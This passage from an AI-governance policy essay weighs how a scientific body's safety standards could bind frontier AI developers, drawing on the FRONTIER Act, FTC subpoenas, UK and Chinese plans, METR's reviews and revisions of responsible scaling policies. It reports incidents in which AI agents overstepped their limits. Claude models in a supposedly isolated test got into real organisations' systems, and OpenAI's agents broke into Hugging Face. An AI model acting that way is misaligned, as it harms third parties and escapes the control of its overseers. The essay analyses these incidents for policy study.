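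Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee separately approved a bill on 25 June to establish CAISI in law. This could matter for standards because, if the bill became law, Congress would have to repeal it to abolish the centre.

The sponsors of the June draft introduced a narrower bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further than California's law in several ways:

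1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.
2. Large developers would have to publish and comply with a framework. It would have to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches".
3. An independent auditor would check every year whether each developer had complied with its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other.
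4. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also face an assessment by a licensed verifier. It would judge whether the framework was good enough.

Scientists could influence this system through the expert panels that the government would consult before granting or revoking a verifier's licence. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and a plan for keeping them up to date, and would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. A scientific body with a good set of tests could also supply them to every verifier. That would suit AI better than fixing the tests in law, because models quickly outgrow them.

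The bill's measure of acceptable risk is much less helpful. Developers would have to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's "anticipated benefits" outweighed it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it does not specify a probability. A developer that expected its model to cure diseases could justify a good deal of danger. Under COSPAR's limits, a lander is not allowed more spores because it carries better instruments.

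The bill's supporters also want one set of rules for the whole country. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, contrasted its uniform standards with a patchwork of state laws in the *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A single national rule would also help a standards body, which could persuade one regulator instead of dozens. But if the national rule were weak, overriding the states would remove the only American laws that now penalise a developer for ignoring its framework.

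LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, records only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

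### After the November elections

Democrats won large majorities in both houses in November 2026. Writing in the newsletter Transformer the morning after the vote, Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) expected a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027. It might require tests and government approval for the most powerful models and override fewer state laws. Requiring government approval would provide a way to enforce a standard, as licences do for radiation limits.

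This forecast depends on several uncertain steps. Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats. They would still need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and then President Trump's signature. On 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and rejected calls for guardrails. Democrats may also disagree with one another. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) pointed out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the Democrats who had won were of many types and had little consensus on AI. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's leading Democratic sponsor, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails.

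### Can the government hold a company to its promises?

While Congress debates, most of American developers' safety commitments are promises. The most prominent is the accord that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess them, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*), though its text allows for codifying the steps later. The accord does not name a standard for the controls.

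Consumer protection law might still give such promises some force. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, it must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. A statement can be deceptive even if the company had no duty to make it.

The FTC has used its power over deceptive practices to enforce voluntary promises, mainly in privacy. American companies could choose whether to join the schemes that let them bring personal data over from Europe. Once a company publicly claimed to follow a scheme's principles, the FTC could treat a breach as deception. The same method would work for an AI standard. If a scientific body published one, the FTC could pursue any developer that advertised that it met the standard but did not.

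The agency is now examining how AI developers handle safety. It confirmed its investigation at the end of September 2026, and two weeks later it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each demand ran to 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency may have asked for both marketing material and incident records so that it could compare what the companies told customers with what happened. The FTC does not appear to have accused either company of a breach.

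The commentator Markus Brinsa argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026) that published safety documents could be used in consumer deception cases. Brinsa describes tests in which Anthropic's prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Misinforming a model is not consumer deception, but if a developer had assured its customers that it isolated such tests, the incident could be evidence that the assurance was false.

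There are several reasons why this hook is weaker than it first appears:

- The FTC enforces what a company has promised, so vague promises give it little to work with. Proving that a developer's controls were not "robust" would be difficult.
- A promise about protecting model weights may matter greatly to security experts but hardly at all to someone choosing a chatbot, and the FTC has to show that it mattered to consumers.
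- The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, and fines follow if the company violates the order.
- Enforcement depends on the government of the day. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the focus on its executives appeared to confirm this.

A company can also protect itself by promising less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers in California to publish a framework. The law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance with that framework, and it doesn't require proof that any consumer relied on them.

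### Purchasing, insurance and negligence

Governments can also make a standard a condition of their contracts. The US Defense Department requires contractors that hold sensitive defence information to follow cybersecurity requirements written by NIST, the federal standards institute. NIST has no power over these companies, but a supplier that ignores its requirements can lose the contract. NASA's contracts have a similar effect on private space missions. The US government could add an evaluation or containment standard to its AI contracts in the same way, without a new statute.

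Buyers can also push developers to loosen their restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A developer that sells mostly to private customers would also have less to lose by rejecting a government contract's terms.

Insurers have sometimes made safety standards compulsory when governments did not. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, which was founded in 1894 and tested electrical equipment. A building with untested equipment could be harder to insure. One company, AIUC, is trying something similar for AI agents by selling a standard, an audit and an insurance policy together. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to base them on. Some insurers have responded by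 excluding AI from ordinary business policies. The largest developers may also choose to go without insurance.

Negligence law can give a standard legal force without a contract or a new statute. Someone who suffers harm can sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care, and a published standard is good evidence of what reasonable care involves. A court can rely on the standard even if the industry has not adopted it. In the American *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because neither had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful precaution.

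A scientific body could therefore influence an AI case even if no developer followed its standard. But a court acts only after someone has suffered harm and can show that the developer caused it. Tracing a cyberattack to one model's help would be hard, and applying a standard in court after a catastrophe does not replace preventing it.

### Britain's Manchester Compact and China's planned law

Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, hopes to create something closer to a common international duty. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can control AI and tell when it is going wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and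 AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on control is as general as Article IX, so a scientific body could define it. Britain has already chosen a candidate, its own AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute has the expertise, but it will have to persuade other governments to accept a text written by one government's staff.

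The compact is still a proposal, and governments may well agree only to a political statement. Such a statement could still be useful, since the Outer Space Treaty grew out of a nonbinding declaration made four years earlier. But Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until then, British developers will have no domestic statute of this kind through which the compact could bind them.

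Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. The two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A few days later, Trump played down even that modest step and asked why he would want to do anything when "we're leading".

Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register with the country's internet regulator. Officials assess them against security requirements from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. These requirements became a national standard in November 2025. The standard is formally only "recommended", but it is binding in practice because companies that want to operate legally have little choice but to follow it. Its list of risks mostly covers content, such as political material and discrimination, and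 includes little about weapons or loss of control.

China may soon go further. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, its economic planning agency announced in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If the new law relies on standards as the registration system does, Chinese committees will probably write them. A foreign scientific body could then influence Chinese developers only by persuading those committees to copy its tests.

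## Where do commercial AI developers strain the route?

COSPAR wrote its first guidelines for public space agencies whose own scientists wanted clean data from Mars, but frontier AI is developed by competing companies that bear the cost of any safeguards themselves. These companies also hold most of the evidence a standards body would need, rewrite their safety frameworks themselves, and have some influence over the people who might write a common framework. Some commercial pressures favour a shared standard, but so far they have mainly led companies to publish documents and let in outside evaluators.

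### The cost of going first

NASA and ESA clean their landers with public money, and neither loses customers by doing so. ESA's planetary protection officer put the cost at up to about 5% of a Mars lander mission. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. The two figures measure different things, and the overhead may apply only to the work that OpenAI monitors. But AI developers compete for computing power, so a developer that uses it for monitoring has less for customers and for training its next model.

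Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, but it has some merit. A space agency that cleans its lander protects its own experiment, at least until someone else's dirty lander contaminates the same area. A developer that restricts a dangerous model achieves much less if a rival sells a similar model without restrictions.

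In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve its own AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies to do so, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

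### Evidence that only the developer holds

COSPAR's panel can work largely from published research on microbes and planets. An AI panel would need to know about unreleased models and how developers use them, information that companies treat as trade secrets. METR's recent work at Anthropic illustrates that a company may show an outsider a great deal, but the outsider can publish little of it.

METR investigated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

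METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of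 evidence it could not discuss.

The public evidence does not fully support the conclusion that the pace of progress has doubled. Much of it comes from an index that Anthropic uses to combine benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the company's scores on the index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. An outside scientist could therefore accept all the published data and still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

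A company can also describe the same evidence differently in public and in private. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two. In that version, Anthropic described the estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

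The wording mattered because Anthropic's policy set the threshold at a doubling. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

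Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Details of how it speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, which would add to the danger that the threshold is supposed to detect. It also gave METR far more access than companies usually give outsiders, and METR could tell the public that the redactions were important. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose every redaction in its risk reports, and any formal outside reviewer must judge whether the redactions are reasonable.

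A standards body could set those terms for every developer, so evaluators would not have to negotiate them alone. Turning confidential evidence into a public threshold would be harder. Any microbiologist can repeat COSPAR's spore test and dispute the result, but if only a few reviewers had seen the data behind an AI threshold, everyone else would have to trust those reviewers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

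On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* was first to report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals raised the question of what a developer's staff may tell outsiders. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The *Journal* reported that the researchers had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

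The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, covers both sides. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He added that talking to METR was his job.

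Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The company replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not explain what the researchers had done.

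The accounts don't entirely contradict each other, since researchers can break rules on confidential information while doing legitimate safety work. Outsiders cannot judge whether that happened without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised.

The dismissals' effect on other staff may matter more to a standards body. COSPAR's panel includes space agency employees who know what their engineers can do, and an AI panel would need similar knowledge from developers' staff. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

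OpenAI has since made the rules more explicit. On 16 November it announced a pilot in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for secure on-site work, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. This is some evidence against the charge that the company wants to shut METR out. However, OpenAI wrote the protocols, and another developer could write quite different ones.

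Anthropic lets its staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously, including to an executive outside the reporting line of the officer who runs the policy, and promises to protect them from retaliation. These protections cover reports within the company, whereas the dispute at OpenAI concerned communication with outsiders.

### Frameworks that developers can rewrite

A developer that writes its own safety framework can also change it when compliance becomes difficult. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the company's directors. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The main changes went in both directions:

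| Date | What Anthropic relaxed or narrowed | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped tests fixed in advance; allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | Dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level early | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security must stop | None |
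| February 2026 | Turned its strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| April 2026 | None | The trust's power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for AI research; cut the number of staff guaranteed an unredacted risk report | Public disclosure that redactions exist |

The May 2025 change came in the same month that Anthropic first activated ASL-3. The company explained that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat it was concerned about depended on large numbers of people getting past the safeguards. That may be right, but a developer about to apply a standard is badly placed to decide which attackers the standard can leave out.

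OpenAI has also loosened its rules. It used to promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. Its April 2025 framework allowed "high" risk models with suitable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The Decoder adds that OpenAI may adjust its requirements in response to a less careful rival only if the overall level of risk does not increase.

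Google has a similar clause for security. If several developers have such clauses, the least careful one can lead the others to relax their safeguards without anyone deciding that this is safe. Under COSPAR's spore limits, by contrast, ESA may not put more spores on a lander just because another agency sent a dirty one.

Anthropic's clauses on competitors are different, and some of them push its standards up. They concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The company makes three promises:

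- If it has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though not necessarily by delaying.

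These promises don't cover what may be the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. None of the promises applies unless Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals, which have the same reasons for secrecy as it does.

### Anthropic's November statement

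Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research leaves much to the developer's interpretation. The company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also crosses it if it observes or expects the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. In that case, AI must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

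In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a large contribution from AI would not be enough to cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress was constant or slowing. The change took effect a week before the date by which METR considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch AI progress that feeds on itself, which has been difficult to define.

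The narrower definition did not stop Anthropic from declaring a few months later that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the company's account changed across three versions of its prospectus:

1. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
2. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
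3. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

The day before that last filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

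The distinction matters because Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead and the requirement for outside review of heavily redacted risk reports both apply to highly capable models. If Anthropic has met the threshold only through its expectations for future models, it is arguable whether any of its current models counts. The policy leaves judgement calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

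Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats from people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, checks on its models' behaviour and outside review of its reports. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists the July version as current.

There are good reasons to let developers revise their frameworks. Tests from 2023 would be useless for today's models, and COSPAR also revises its policy. Strict consequences can also discourage honesty. GovAI reports that one justification for Anthropic's rewrite was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The softer policy may have made the November announcement easier. Anthropic made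 that announcement before its current models had met the threshold, when a warning is most useful.

Developers also sometimes apply their own rules even when those rules burden them. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with Critical cyber ability, which required stronger safeguards. But two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that the company was rewriting the framework that defined this level. A standards body could let developers update their tests but not the definition of each threshold, much as NASA chooses how to clean a lander but does not decide alone what Category IV means.

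### Developers outside the arrangements

Outside evaluators mostly examine companies that invite them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents go rogue inside the companies that build them, covered only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It included no Chinese developers, and none were among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice. Coverage varies by scheme even among American companies, since Meta took part in METR's pilot but refused to sign the code.

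Voluntary schemes can also penalise openness. METR was able to criticise Anthropic's August report because Anthropic had let METR staff read the private version. A developer that never gives evaluators access avoids that kind of criticism, though it may attract suspicion. Regulators can reduce this advantage of secrecy by requiring all developers to disclose some information, as the EU and California have begun to do.

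A developer that stays outside the standard also makes it more expensive for those inside to meet. Anthropic recommends basing a model's security on the strongest likely attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide scheme. Companies in the scheme would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Each capable developer that joins would therefore leave the others with fewer potential attackers to prepare for, though hostile states would remain.

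Evaluation could still cover some nonmembers because anyone can test a model with downloadable weights without asking its developer. The British and American institutes have already assessed China's Kimi K3. Planetary protection lacks this advantage because nobody can count the spores on a private lander without the owner's permission, and the review of Beresheet missed the tardigrades on board.

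A test result cannot undo the release of a model's weights, however. It could still warn software companies and governments what the model can do, and might embarrass the developer into testing better before its next release. Testing would be much less effective against a Chinese or American company that keeps its weights private and refuses to take part.

### Influence over the people who write the rules

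The companies that would have to follow a standard already support many of the people best qualified to write it. METR, for example, depends on several developers for access and tokens. According to its home page, it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It also belongs to a consortium run by the US standards institute NIST, is a partner of Britain's AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. The companies therefore partly control how much a leading adviser to several governments can learn. This is not improper, and a regulator would be foolish to ignore METR's experience.

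Anthropic's policy has fairly strict rules on conflicts of interest. Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers and their managers also may not have family or romantic ties to its staff, and reviewers' income and success should not depend entirely on AI companies. Anthropic still has a conflict of interest because it chooses its own reviewers, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. A standards body that assigned reviewers itself would remove this conflict.

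METR's record suggests that access has not stopped it from criticizing developers. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it found that a staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. In November it suggested that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. These few cases come from a company that agreed to be examined, so they do not show how an evaluator would behave if a developer threatened to end its access.

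Companies can also lobby against rules instead of trying to shape the science. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. Governor Newsom vetoed it and the following year signed SB 53, which required less. Newsom had his own objections to the first bill, so the companies' opposition may not have been decisive.

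NASA wrote or inspired many of the COSPAR guidelines that it later followed. Its scientists' influence often made the rules stricter, because they wanted to protect their search for life. AI developers also have some interest in avoiding catastrophe, but they have a more immediate interest in releasing products. A panel dominated by their employees would probably be slow to write a rule that delayed a release.

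### Commercial reasons to accept a common standard

Access to the European market has led most of the leading American developers to sign the EU's code, even though the duties behind it come from a foreign legislature. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that explains how its practices align with the code and with California's law. OpenAI describes its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation, with practices that go beyond what the law requires. The laws have therefore changed what the company documents, but it is harder to tell whether they have changed how it treats a dangerous model.

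Accidents seem to have had a stronger effect. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, accepted the cost of extra monitoring and started rewriting its framework. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Fear of a *rival's* accident should work the same way, because one company's disaster could bring all of them hostile laws and lost customers. The evidence is mostly indirect. Six companies signed the White House accord on internal controls in September, and OpenAI was the only one whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. Political pressure may explain their signatures just as well.

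Business customers can persuade developers to follow an outside standard when it does not interfere with the product. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such certificates reassure companies that buy AI services, but the standard covers an organisation's procedures and does not limit what its models may do. Customers may also want fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Insurers have had little influence so far, because they lack the loss records needed to reward developers for meeting a standard.

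Developers may be most willing to accept a standard that also binds their competitors. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the company's policy is open to outside bodies enforcing standards through voluntary schemes. It is easy for a company to support a common rule before one exists, but the large DNA suppliers kept supporting mandatory screening after paying for screening themselves, because they wanted cheaper competitors to face the same cost.
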